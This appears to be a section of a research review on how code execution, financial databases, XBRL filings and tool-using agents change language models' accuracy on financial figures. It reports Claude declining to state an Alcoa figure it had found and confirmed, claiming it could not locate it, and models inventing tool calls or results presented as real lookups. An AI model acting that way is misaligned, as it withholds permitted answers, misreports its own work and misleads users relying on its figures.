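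These gains could have come from writing the code, which forces a model to be explicit, or from running it. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* They gave six models 40 kinds of algorithmic task, including arithmetic with long numbers, sorting and graph problems. The models tried to solve each problem in prose, then wrote a program and worked out what it would print without running it. The researchers then ran the same program in an interpreter.

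The models answered 17.2% of the tasks correctly when they reasoned in prose, 17.4% when they simulated their own code and 48.8% when the interpreter ran it. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from running the code, and the advantage grew as the tasks became harder. None of the tasks were financial, and most were far harder than calculating a margin. Even with the interpreter, the models failed just over half the time, so writing a correct program was still difficult.

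Code may not help when the arithmetic is easy. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the six models in the previous study, on 1,000 school-level problems and on versions with small changes, such as different names or numbers. With written reasoning, accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points on the changed versions. It fell slightly more with two methods that used code, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

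Chain-of-thought prompting only asks a model to show its steps. Developers now also train models to reason at length before answering, which might make code less useful. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) compared such models with ordinary ones that could write and run code repeatedly, and the ordinary models did better across eight varied tasks. Code can apparently replace some of that training, but this comparison doesn't measure how much code helps a model that has already had the training.

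A more recent study, *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), trained small models on the same questions with solutions written either in prose or as executable expressions in Lean, a language better known for computer-checked proofs. It also tested two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. Accuracy held up better on complex problems with the executable solutions. The study records programs that fail to run separately from those that run but return a wrong answer, which a user is less likely to notice.

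### Code on real financial statements

The most informative financial comparison is *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026). They collected 95 annual reports from 19 Chinese liquor companies and asked four models for 14 indicators from each report. Each model answered directly, then with written reasoning, then with code. In the code version, the model first listed the figures and formulas it needed, then turned the list into a Python program. If the program crashed or left a result blank, the model received the error and could try again up to three times.

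The table shows the percentage of right answers for two of the models on selected indicators.

| Indicator | What it requires | Qwen3-235B, written / code | GPT-oss-120B, written / code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | Copying one figure | 92.6 / 90.5 | 92.6 / 92.6 |
| Free cash flow | One subtraction | 52.6 / 70.5 | 87.4 / 87.4 |
| Quick ratio | (Current assets − inventory) / current liabilities | 49.5 / 81.1 | 55.8 / 40.0 |
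| Receivable days | 365 / (revenue / average receivables) | 35.8 / 67.4 | 37.9 / 68.4 |
| Inventory days | 365 / (cost of goods sold / average inventory) | 2.1 / 3.2 | 4.2 / 25.3 |
| Average of all 14 | | 59.7 / 67.3 | 67.6 / 72.6 |

GPT-oss-120B provides the closest evidence on models that reason at length, because OpenAI trained it to reason before it answers. Code raised its average by 5 points, mostly because its accuracy on indicators that combine the income statement with the balance sheet rose from 42.1% to 59.8%. But it did much worse on the quick ratio with code, and its accuracy on profit growth fell from 61.1% to 47.4%.

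Using code sometimes made smaller models less accurate at simple lookups. Qwen3-32B copied operating cash flow correctly 92.6% of the time with written reasoning but 68.4% with code. Zhao and colleagues suggest having the model answer simple questions directly and sending only complex ones to the interpreter.

The study attributes the gains largely to moving the arithmetic out of the model, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B gained 18 points on free cash flow, which takes a single subtraction. Listing the inputs first probably helped the model identify which line of the statement counts as capital spending, but the study didn't test that step without the interpreter.

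The errors on inventory days are even harder to explain as arithmetic mistakes, because the formula has the same form as the one for receivable days. With code, Qwen3-235B got 67.4% right on receivable days and 3.2% on inventory days. It also did well on gross margin and the quick ratio, which use cost of goods sold and inventory, so it could usually find those figures. The reference answers for inventory days may follow a different definition from the one the models used, in which case a correctly executed formula would still be marked wrong.

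Other studies combine an interpreter with other tools. *FinAcumen* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B a code interpreter, a data lookup, a chart reader and a final answer check. The model's accuracy on the easy part of a financial reasoning benchmark rose from 59.17% to 74.08%, and to 81.67% when it could also consult notes on earlier successes and mistakes. The interpreter kept its variables between calls, so the model didn't have to retype intermediate results, which removes one source of error. But better arithmetic can't account for much of the improvement on a test of locating figures in SEC filings, where the same tools raised accuracy from 27.67% to 55.15%.

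### A pipeline for bank deposits

Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena took the arithmetic away from the model altogether. Their system, CIFQA, answers questions about fixed deposits using calculation programs that they wrote in advance. It works in five stages, and a language model handles all but the fourth. For the 500,000-rupee deposit, they would go roughly as follows:

1. The router decides that the question needs a calculation rather than an explanation of the bank's rules.
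2. The extractor picks out the amount, the five-year term and the type of customer.
3. The planner selects the formula for quarterly compounding.
4. The programs look up the rate, count the periods and calculate the interest.
5. The response generator puts the result into a sentence.

The programs also cover conventions that are easy to get wrong. For example, simple interest on this deposit for 91 days is 8,851 rupees if the bank uses a 365-day year and 8,827 if it uses a 366-day year. A calculator would produce either figure without flagging a wrong year length, but the 24-rupee difference is well above the one rupee that Parekh and colleagues allow.

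The researchers wrote 126 test questions, 101 of which required calculation, and compared CIFQA with three chatbots that had the formulas and interest rates. The error rates below count every unacceptable answer, whatever the cause.

| System | Error rate, 101 calculation questions | Accuracy, all 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFQA with Llama-Scout-17B | 4.46% | 90.87% |
| CIFQA with Llama-70B | 10.40% | not reported |
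| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.34% | 86.90% |
| Gemini 3 | 29.70% | 74.60% |
| CIFQA with Llama-8B | 31.19% | not reported |
| GPT-5.3 | 54.95% | 53.57% |

The pipeline did best on questions with several dependent steps. For instance, when a customer withdrew a deposit early, the bank's penalty rules changed both the rate and the term. CIFQA got 93% of these questions right, compared with 79% for Claude, 36% for Gemini and 25% for GPT-5.3.

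All three versions of CIFQA used the same programs, so the rise in errors from 4.46% to 31.19% with Llama-8B, the smallest model, must have come from the stages that a language model handles. If the extractor misses that a customer is a senior citizen, for example, the programs will calculate the interest correctly but at a rate half a percentage point too low. Such mistakes made the pipeline with Llama-8B slightly worse than Gemini 3 on its own. This result is hard to reconcile with Parekh and colleagues' conclusion that a system's design matters more than the size of its model.

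When the researchers switched off the rate lookup but left the other calculation programs running, the error rate rose to 23.27%, higher than Claude's. Presumably the language model then had to supply the rate itself. Much of CIFQA's advantage on what the paper calls "arithmetic hallucination" therefore came from using the right rate.

The chatbots outperformed CIFQA on questions that depended less on calculation. When users asked about patterns in the rate table, such as how rates varied with the length of the deposit, CIFQA got 58% right and the chatbots got 67% to 83%. On questions about the bank's policies, CIFQA got 72% and the chatbots got 88% to 100%. Over all 126 questions, CIFQA's lead over Claude shrank to the equivalent of five correct answers, too few to rule out chance.

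Even the advantage on calculations is hard to interpret, because the paper contradicts itself about whether the chatbots could use tools. It mentions that the same models did much worse in preliminary runs without their chat interfaces, so the interfaces must have contributed something, possibly a code interpreter. Parekh and colleagues also say that they refined their prompts on 21 questions and report results on the rest, but the published percentages match a total of 126. Either the 21 were additional questions or the test included questions used to refine the prompts.

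### Ready-made functions for cryptocurrency data

Kolonin and colleagues built Time Series Augmented Generation (TSAG), a system that gives a model a list of functions for analyzing cryptocurrency trading, including ones for the latest price, the volatility over a period, and the correlation between two currencies. The model chooses a function and fills in the details, such as the currency and the number of days. The function returns a result, and the model turns it into a sentence.

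For their test of 100 questions, the researchers replaced the functions with stubs, which return a prepared response without calculating anything. In one example, the system outputs a seven-day correlation of 1.0 between bitcoin and ether, evidently a placeholder, since it would mean that their prices moved in perfect step. Researchers can use stubs to test whether a model calls the right function without interference from changing prices, but not to test whether the complete system gets a real figure right.

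The table shows how often each model's calls matched the reference exactly, and its hallucination score, which measures divergence from the expected response.

| Model | Exact match of tool calls | Hallucination score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.86 | 0.17 |
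| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.66 | 0.37 |

The two columns give almost the same ranking, probably because a model that calls the right stub receives the expected response and only has to repeat it, while a model that calls the wrong one receives the response to a different question. If so, much of what the score counts as hallucination is grounded error. In one conversation, for example, a user wanted the correlation between two currencies, but the model called the function that compares two exchanges.

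The functions' default settings can hide such mistakes. If a call doesn't name an exchange, the function uses Binance. This is convenient for short questions, but if the user asked about another exchange and the model left it out, the function would return a Binance figure without warning. Kolonin and colleagues saw less capable models rely on defaults in this way. Some errors also occurred because the function descriptions didn't fit within the 4,096-token input limit, so models couldn't identify the settings properly. Doubling the limit solved the problem.

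The researchers published no figures for their runs without functions, so readers can use the scores to rank the nine models but not to measure how much the functions reduced wrong answers.

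## Tools that query a financial database

A code interpreter computes with whatever figures the model enters, whereas a structured-data tool supplies the figures, so the model doesn't have to recall them or find them in a long filing.

In an early test, reported in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, Kang and Liu (2023) asked four models 560 questions, each about the highest or lowest price of one of 70 shares on one of four dates in 2022. Llama 2's training text covered the period that included these dates, but neither version of the model gave any exact prices. The chat version answered every question, missed by about $6,380 on average, and got the whole-dollar amount right only 2.7% of the time. Few shares cost anywhere near that much, so a small number of enormous answers probably account for most of the average error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined every question.

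The researchers then tried several remedies. In one, they described a Python function to the models and had each model write a call to it, such as `get_stock_price_on_date('CC', '2022-05-23', 'highest')`, to fetch the price.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone: average error | $6,358 | $6,381 | declined | declined |
| Memory, with sample prices in the prompt: average error | $489 | $235 | not tested | not tested |
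| Memory, with DoLa: average error | $6,858 | $6,460 | not tested | not tested |
| Function call, no example: correct calls | 76.4% | 91.2% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Function call, one example: correct calls | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sample prices all belonged to one company and lay between $8 and $13. They brought the answers much closer on average, but none was exact. The models had apparently learned what a share price usually looks like, but not the prices of these shares. DoLa compares a model's later layers with its earlier ones, on the theory that the later layers hold more factual knowledge. It made the average error slightly worse, since it can't recover a price that the model never stored. Kang and Liu tested retrieval only on abbreviations, ticker symbols and financial terms, so the study can't show whether retrieval or a function works better for prices. Retrieval helped a good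 deal on the tasks they did test, raising the Llama 2 chat model's accuracy on ticker symbols from 16.5% to 69.3%.

The function results look somewhat better than they are. Without an example, only 47.5% of the basic Llama 2 model's replies contained a valid call, so the 76.4% must be a share of those replies, or about 36% of all questions. Kang and Liu also marked only the call, not the sentence a model would have written from the returned price. Their questions already contained the ticker, date and type of price, so the model only had to copy them into a template.

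In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a small scale with the final answers included. They asked Mistral-7B for the current share prices of ten large companies. From memory, it was off by 210% on average and never came within 5%. More than half of that average came from Amazon, which the model priced at $3,400 when the true price was $254.21. Its answers for Amazon and Alphabet match prices from before those companies split their shares, so it had probably memorized old prices. When the researchers put the live quotes in the prompt, the model repeated all ten correctly.

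### Finding the company, the metric and the period

A question about a company's accounts usually takes more than one call. With the three tools in Kim and Huang's test, the shortest route to the invented company's revenue for fiscal 2023 would be:

1. The model sends the company's name or ticker and receives an identifier.
2. It sends the identifier with a keyword such as "revenue" and receives a list of matching series, with names like "Income Statement | Revenue | Total".
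3. It sends the identifier, the chosen series and a period label, and receives 480 million.

The tool guarantees only that the value belongs to the identifier, series and period in the last call, so the model must still match all three to the question.

The company is usually the easiest part of a query to get right, but the software around the model can select the wrong one. In a live trial by Rajpurohit and colleagues, a user asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. The system replied that NVIDIA's revenue had grown 7.6% to $7.10 billion. The growth rate was correct for the figures the system had, but those figures came from a sample file about AMD, a competitor, which the unfinished system read instead of live data.

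Finding the metric is harder because the database may list net revenue, total revenue, revenue from operations and revenue by region, and the keyword search has to return the right one before the model can choose it. Claude Opus 4.5's first search for a series succeeded on 87% of questions, and the model answered 92.9% of those correctly. When the first search failed, the model made between 4 and 18 further calls and answered 76.6% correctly. The first search succeeded for 95% of questions about cash flow, where companies use fairly standard line items, but for only 79% of those about operating measures such as production or store counts.

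Kim and Huang reran 58 of the failed searches without specifying a period. In 32 cases the series still didn't appear, so the keywords were the problem. In the other 26 it did, so the model had searched for the right series but specified a period for which the database had no entry.

Even the right record can contain several numbers, because companies often report results for the year to date as well as for the latest quarter. Suppose a company earned 55 million in the first six months of a year and 90 million in the first nine, so it earned 35 million in the third quarter. If it earns 42 million in the same quarter a year later, its quarterly profit has risen by 20%. A model that compares the 42 million with the nine-month figure of 90 million will report a fall of 53%.

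*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind in a test where models had to calculate single-quarter figures from year-to-date statements. One model used the right figure for the later quarter but the year-to-date profit for the earlier one. Scores for "caliber alignment", which covers this kind of matching, ranged from 54% for GLM-5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1. Those models had the statements in their input, but a model querying a database that stores both quarterly and year-to-date figures has to make the same choice.

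Agents have to do more themselves in Snorkel AI's *Finance Reasoning*, a test of 79 questions written with financial experts. They must find the right tables of 10-K data and write their own database queries in SQL. Each answer takes an average of 12 steps of reasoning and tool use. Snorkel AI reports that older and smaller models did poorly, with o3-mini scoring about 30% and Mistral Large 10%. Many of the questions also require interpretation, so the scores don't measure lookup alone.

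### Accuracy with and without the database

FinRetrieval, Kim and Huang's benchmark, has 500 questions about companies in 41 countries. The answer to each is a single number. The questions cover ordinary accounting items, such as Stryker's amortization expense in 2020, and more specialized figures, such as the number of laser projection systems in Imax's order backlog. About 59% of the questions concern a quarter, 33% a full year and 8% a half-year. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions from the database entry and a screenshot of the source document.

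The 14 configurations combine four models with different tools and settings. All 14 could search the web, and eight could also query the database. "Reasoning" in the table means the model's extended reasoning mode was switched on or, for Gemini, which has no off setting, set to high.

| Model | Web search | Database | Web search, reasoning | Database, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0% | 88.0% | 19.8% | 90.8% |
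| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.0% | 86.6% | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.2% | 80.2% | 70.8% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 81.8% | not tested | 86.0% |

With reasoning, the three leading models were within 1.6 percentage points of each other when they used the database, which is less than the margin of error, but 51 points apart when they used web search. In this test, the choice of model hardly mattered once the database was available.

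Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 most, adding 9 points with the database and almost 20 without it. The non-reasoning version searched for a data series about once per question, compared with 1.78 times for Claude Opus, and tended to use whatever it found. Kim and Huang found that the reasoning version searched only slightly more but chose more carefully from the results.

The test favored the database. Kim and Huang work for its owner, Daloopa, and drew every question from it, so the test doesn't show whether a model would refuse, search the web or pick a neighboring figure if the database had no answer. They also left out figures that Daloopa had calculated itself or that no person had checked, about 9% of the entries. GPT-5.1 had access to the database's own labels when it wrote the questions, so the wording may have made the right series easier to find than a user's wording would.

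### How much of the gap was refusal

Access to the database raised Claude Opus's accuracy by 71 points, GPT-5.2's by 18, and Gemini's by 21. Kim and Huang conclude that the availability of tools matters more than the choice of model. But refusals counted as errors, and Claude refused far more often than the others. With web search alone, it often found a plausible answer but didn't give it. For example, when asked about Alcoa's forecast for maintenance costs, Claude found the correct answer, $10 million, in a search result, ran five more searches to confirm it, and then replied that it could not locate the amount.

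The paper reports a 55% "gave up" rate for Claude, apparently as a share of all its answers. Daloopa's *The promise and the gap*, the company's own account of the same test, describes it as a share of Claude's failures. Claude failed on 401 of the 500 questions, so by that account it gave up on about 221, or 44% of all questions. That leaves at most 180 wrong figures, or 36%. The number of wrong figures may be lower, because the rate covers only cases where Claude had found something relevant, and it probably also refused some questions when it had found nothing.

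Claude failed on 46 questions (9.2%) with the database, so it gave at most 46 wrong figures. The table shows the same calculation for the other two models, which gave up in 8% and under 1% of their failures.

| Model, with reasoning | Gain in accuracy | Wrong figures, web search | Wrong figures, database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 points | up to 36% | up to 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18 points | up to 27% | up to 11% |
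| Gemini 3 Pro | 21 points | up to 31% | up to 9% |

By this estimate, the database reduced wrong figures by about 27 points for Claude, 16 for GPT-5.2 and 21 for Gemini. These reductions are much closer together than the models' accuracy gains, because most of Claude's extra gain came from questions it had refused without the database. If the 55% were instead a share of all answers, Claude would have given wrong figures on 25% of questions without the database, and the reduction would be 16 points. On either reading, well under half of Claude's 71-point gain in accuracy came from fewer wrong figures.

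Even so, the remaining effect is not small. With web search, Claude gave 99 right figures and up to 180 wrong ones, so nearly two out of three figures it stated may have been wrong. With the database, fewer than one in ten were wrong. Part of that difference must also come from Claude's web search tool, which was more limited than the other two.

An earlier Daloopa test, *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, avoids the denominator problem by counting refusals separately. Researchers typed 500 single-number questions into the web versions of five chatbots, and into Claude Opus 4.1 with the database connected.

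| Claude Opus 4.1 | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in web search | 157 | 159 | 184 |
| With the database | 458 | 1 | 41 |

With the database, wrong answers fell from 36.8% of all questions to 8.2%, close to the estimate for the newer Claude model. But Daloopa required an exact match, so a reply of 1,459 million counted as wrong if the company had reported 1,458.7 million. Daloopa attributed 83 of the 184 wrong answers given without the database to rounding or formatting. When answers could differ by up to 1%, Claude scored 67.5% without the database and 94.7% with it. These percentages must leave out refusals, because Claude answered only 68% of the questions without the database but scored 86.3% at a tolerance of 20%. On that basis, about 111 of its answers were off by more than 1% without the database, compared with about 26 with it.

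The database also looks more necessary when judged by Claude's results than by those of the other chatbots. ChatGPT, running GPT-5 Thinking with its ordinary web search, got 64.2% of answers exactly right and 76.2% within 1%. Switching from ChatGPT with web search to Claude with the database would have raised exact matches by 27 points, compared with 60 points for switching from Claude with web search.

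### The errors that remain

Kim and Huang traced the cause of each of the 46 failures by Claude Opus when it used reasoning and the database. The model used the wrong period in 29 of them and the wrong metric in 9. One was a sign error, and the other 7 included choosing a year-to-date figure instead of a quarterly one and misreading the data.

The 29 period errors all stem from how the database labels its entries. The most common cause is the mismatch from the worked example, in which Daloopa labels a fiscal year by its start and agents label it by its end. Agents can also confuse fiscal and calendar quarters. The gun maker Smith & Wesson ends its fiscal year in April, so its fourth fiscal quarter of 2015 ran from February to April 2015. An agent asked for the fourth calendar quarter instead and received results for a period about eight months later.

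Agents can also retrieve the wrong forecast, because the database stores forecasts under the period in which a company makes them. On 11 March 2021, the software company Domo forecast revenue of at least $56.5 million for the first quarter of its fiscal 2022. An agent queried "2022Q1" when it should have queried "2020FY", and got $60 million, a figure Domo announced later. Some annual totals appear only under the fourth quarter. Marriott Vacations' contract sales for the whole of 2020 are under "2020Q4", so an agent that queries "2020FY" won't find them.

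Differences in when companies' fiscal years end account for much of the variation in accuracy. For companies with December year-ends, Claude got about 96% of questions right, both in the United States and elsewhere. It got 78.6% of 42 questions right for September year-ends and 64.7% of 17 for March year-ends, which are common in Japan. With only 17 questions, the true rate for March could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, but a difference this large from the December companies is unlikely to be chance. Claude did 5.6 points better on US companies than on others because more of the foreign companies have year-ends other than December.

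Most of these failures are grounded errors, because the agent asked for a real series or period and repeated what the database returned. Kim and Huang have no category for invented figures, so some could be among the "other" errors, which make up 100 of the 501 agent errors across all eight configurations with the database. They published the traces, so a reader could check.

A few agents made errors after retrieving the right number. One retrieved the correct figure for a fiscal half-year and then split it between calendar periods, which the question had not asked for. The number it calculated appears in no filing, but this is still a grounded error because the calculation started from a real figure.

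Kim and Huang argue that better tool documentation could remove nearly two-thirds of the remaining errors, the 29 that involve periods. If it removed them all, Claude's accuracy would rise from 90.8% to 96.6%. A sentence in the tool's description might be enough to fix the errors involving forecasts and annual totals. The fiscal-year errors need more, because applying the naming rule also requires the date each company's fiscal year ends. Kim and Huang suggest returning that date with the data, or letting the tool accept either naming convention. They did not rerun the test with these changes, so the improvement is an estimate.

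Documentation would help less with the nine errors in which the agent chose a plausible but wrong metric from a list of similar names, such as a component instead of the total. The agent would need clearer names or definitions for each series, and Daloopa covers thousands of companies, many of which use their own measures. Fixing these nine errors as well would bring accuracy to 98.4%.

Some disagreements about periods come from the question itself. In the earlier chatbot test, Daloopa asked for the overseas building backlog of Hazama Ando, a Japanese construction company, at the end of fiscal 2022. The reference answer was 10,969 million yen. Grok answered 14,569 million, which it dated to the year ended March 2023 and called fiscal 2022. Daloopa marked this as the fiscal 2023 figure. If Grok had the date right, it followed the naming rule that Kim and Huang describe for Daloopa's own database,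 and the reference answer followed the other one. Primer's *From 90% to 100%* (2026), by a competing vendor, also disputes several FinRetrieval reference answers, including one for Planet Labs, whose fiscal year ends on 31 January. Giving the period's closing date in the question would avoid these disagreements.

The chatbot test also suggests that a database helps with fiscal years, even when its labels cause errors. For 170 companies whose fiscal year differs from the calendar year, Claude got 88.2% exactly right with the database and 17.6% without it. ChatGPT had the second-highest score, 42.4%. A database uses one of the two naming conventions consistently, while web pages mix them.

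### Questions written for a document

Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, tested a different database on questions that its owner had not written. They built a set of MCP tools for data from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), including income statements, balance sheets, segment revenues and pension plans. A model specifies the company, the period and the scale, and receives a whole statement instead of a single value. They used the 5,703 questions in *FinDER*, which financial experts wrote from 10-K filings in the abbreviated style of working analysts. One question reads "Delta in CBOE Data & Access Solutions rev from 2021-23." To answer it, a model has to recognize "Data & Access Solutions" as one of Cboe's revenue lines, find the 2021 and 2023 figures, and subtract.

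GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, both answered the questions and judged the answers. It scored 69.7% on the 990 questions about financial figures and about 50% on the other 4,713. Its best result, 80.4%, was for questions that required several different calculations. That figure covers only the 204 of 277 such questions for which the judge rated the retrieved data as relevant, so it shows how well the model calculates when the tools return relevant data. If the model got the other 73 wrong, its accuracy on all 277 would be 59%.

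The judge's scores are also hard to trust. The published totals put the model's accuracy at about 61% on the financial questions for which the tools had returned nothing very relevant. On the other categories, it did slightly better without relevant data (about 50%) than with it (47.6%). Either the judge often misjudged relevance, or it accepted answers that sounded reasonable but didn't depend on the data. Mansouri and colleagues adjusted the judge's instructions to stop it from rejecting answers over small rounding differences, and they acknowledge that this risks letting wrong answers through.

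In smaller runs without tools, GPT-4o mini refused to answer instead of guessing, even about years its training covered. Mansouri and colleagues take this as evidence that its correct answers with tools came from LSEG's data and not from memory. It also means the tools turned refusals into a mix of right and wrong answers. With tools, the model failed 30% of the financial questions, but the study doesn't separate wrong figures from refusals among these failures. If most were wrong figures, the tools made the system far more useful but also increased the number of wrong figures.

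The tools worked worst on questions that only make sense alongside a particular document. A question about a single annual report can leave out the year, because the passage that contains the answer also shows the date. A database covering many years doesn't show which year is meant, so the model has to guess. For questions about risks, strategy or legal matters, the model often called an unsuitable tool or none, since the tools return mainly numbers. On average, the judge gave the retrieved data a relevance score of 72.5% for financial questions and 20.5% for the rest.

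The researchers recommend sending numerical questions to the database and qualitative ones to document retrieval. That seems sensible, but they did not test document retrieval on the same questions, so their results don't show that the database is more accurate for numerical ones.

### Tagged filings

Daloopa and LSEG sell their data, but company filings are free in XBRL, a format that labels the figures. *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026) reports on the largest test of whether XBRL helps models. Marcelo Farr and three other researchers gave a model financial data from 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023 as plain text, HTML (the format of web pages) or XBRL. The questions covered 26 measures from the main statements and the notes, according to XBRL US (2025), an organization that promotes the format.

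The model's error rate was 18.24% with plain text, 15.75% with HTML and 9.19% with XBRL. XBRL helped most with scale errors, which almost disappeared because it stores full dollar amounts and the model doesn't have to find and apply a note such as "in millions".

The researchers put hallucinations at under 2% in all three formats when the model had the filing data, so most of the mistakes were real figures that the model had misread or confused with another line item. The format can't prevent a model from choosing the wrong tag. Errors were more frequent for large and complex companies, and for figures in the notes than for those in the main statements. Models remember large companies best, so the same companies can rank in opposite order on tests of recall and tests of reading. A newer version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes than the older one in some areas, especially with HTML.

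In that study the model received the data directly. A raw XBRL file is much harder to use because each figure carries only a reference code for its period, and the dates are in a separate part of the file. In *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2025), researchers uploaded Coca-Cola's file to GPT-4o and asked for the company's return on assets in fiscal 2023. The model wrote code that searched the reference codes for dates such as "2023", but the codes were only serial numbers, so it found nothing. In another attempt it read the file but couldn't identify the code for fiscal 2023. When the researchers pasted the relevant statements into the input, the model gave the right final answer but still mixed up the codes and values for total assets.

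Supplying every tagged fact is also expensive. In July 2026, Tesseract Academy ran a pilot with the annual reports of three British companies, and its model extracted 88.9% of figures correctly from XBRL at 2.9 times the token cost. Three companies are too few for a reliable accuracy figure, but the cost is a good reason to have a program search the file and return only the requested fact.

XBRL US (2026) has built a set of MCP tools that query its database of public filings. The tools also return any data quality problems recorded when a filing was loaded, which could show that a company had tagged a figure wrongly. XBRL US presented the tools as an illustration and did not report accuracy results. A model using them would not have to handle the period codes that GPT-4o failed to handle, but it would still have to pick the right concept from a long list of similar tags, as Claude had to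 with Daloopa's series.

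## Agents that choose their own tools

In most of the tests so far, the researchers decided how a model would get its figures. They pasted in a page, set up a search program, or wrote questions that one database could answer. An agent decides how to get the figures itself. If a user asks how the invented company's operating margin changed, the agent can query a database, open the 10-K, search the web, or answer from memory. After each result, it also has to judge whether it has enough information to answer.

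An agent that skips the lookup must answer from memory. An agent that stops searching too early may guess the missing information, and one that searches too long can run out of time or input space before it answers.

### Picking a tool

An agent may have to choose among hundreds of tools, many with similar names and purposes. Zhu and colleagues built FinMCP-Bench, a benchmark with 65 tools, from the logs of an assistant in a Chinese fund company's app and from model-written requests in the same style. Qwen3-235B did best overall among the six models they tested.

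| Type of request | Requests | Needed tools that it called | Called tools that were needed | Exact match with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 145 | 83% | 56% | 60% |
| Several tools, one turn | 249 | 72% | 67% | 11% |
| Several turns of conversation | 219 | 48% | 37% | 3% |

The model found most of the tools it needed within a single turn, but it seldom got the whole sequence right when a request took several calls. It also called tools it didn't need. GPT-OSS-20B did this much more and, judging by its scores, called about five tools for each request that needed one.

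An exact match is a harsh standard, because a different sequence of calls may lead to the same answer. The comparison may also favor Qwen, because most of the researchers work for Alibaba, Qwen's developer, and a closely related Qwen model wrote the synthetic requests and their reference calls.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, also examined what models did with the results. They gave 13 models 800 requests and 247 tools from a financial data provider, and compared each run with a reference run that experts had reviewed. Claude Opus 4.6 chose tools best, with an F1 score of 0.896. F1 combines the share of needed tools that a model called (R) with the share of its calls that were needed (P):

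F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The same model scored only 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 5 for using the information it retrieved, and no other model scored higher. The highest score for a correct final answer was 3.00, from GPT-5.4. Choosing the right tool evidently did not ensure that a model used the results well or answered correctly. The gap between tool choice and these other scores may be wider than it looks, because the reference runs came from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave these three models an advantage on tool choice. However, Cao and colleagues deliberately included many requests on which a first attempt had failed, so the answer scores are probably lower than they would be for ordinary requests.

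Their training experiment shows why an agent's stopping point matters. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters learned to imitate good runs, which raised its F1 score from 0.33 to 0.60 but also raised the share of runs that ended without an answer from 32% to 44%. In a second round of training, it learned to prefer the reference runs to its own worse ones. Unfinished runs fell to 6%, and the final answers improved. The second round slightly harmed an 8-billion-parameter version, which picked the wrong tool more often, made more calls to compensate, and often filled its input with useless results before it could finish.

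### Invented tool calls

A model can also call a tool that does not exist. This does little harm if the harness checks each call against its list of tools and returns an error for an invented one, because the model can then try again. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes such a check for both the tool's name and the settings in the call. *ToolRLA* (2026) combined a check of tool names, a list of valid tools in the instructions, and training examples in which a model recovers from the error. Invented calls fell from about 8% to under 1% on its own test set. But a call to a real tool for the wrong fiscal year would pass both papers' checks.

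The danger is greater if the model also makes up the tool's result, because the user sees an invented figure presented as a lookup. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 296 tools and requests that only those tools could answer, such as a question about the current time in a named village. The models were given either no tool or an irrelevant one, so the right response was to decline.

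They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B to use tools by rewarding successful runs. Only one version had to write out its reasoning before each tool call.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated, no tool available | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool available | Score on solvable tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
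| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Same, with an instruction not to use unlisted tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, with further training to decline | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in invented tool calls is associated more with the reasoning step than with the reward training. But the version with reasoning also learned far more from its training, doubling its score on solvable tasks, so part of the increase could come from a stronger tendency to call tools. That tendency can't explain all of the increase, because invented calls also rose when the researchers trained the model only on school math problems, without any tools.

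Turning on reasoning in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, had a smaller effect. Its rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool available, or about four more responses out of 296, and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool. All the models were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the requests needed only one step, so the 90% is a poor guide to current commercial agents. Reasoning can also help when the right tool exists. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy with Daloopa's database by 9 points.

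*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) argues that the underlying problem is the reward used in training. On math problems, a response without a number receives no reward, so the model learns to always give one, even when it should decline to answer. This extends OpenAI's argument about benchmark grading to training. Ravikumar adds no new experiment but notes that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models.

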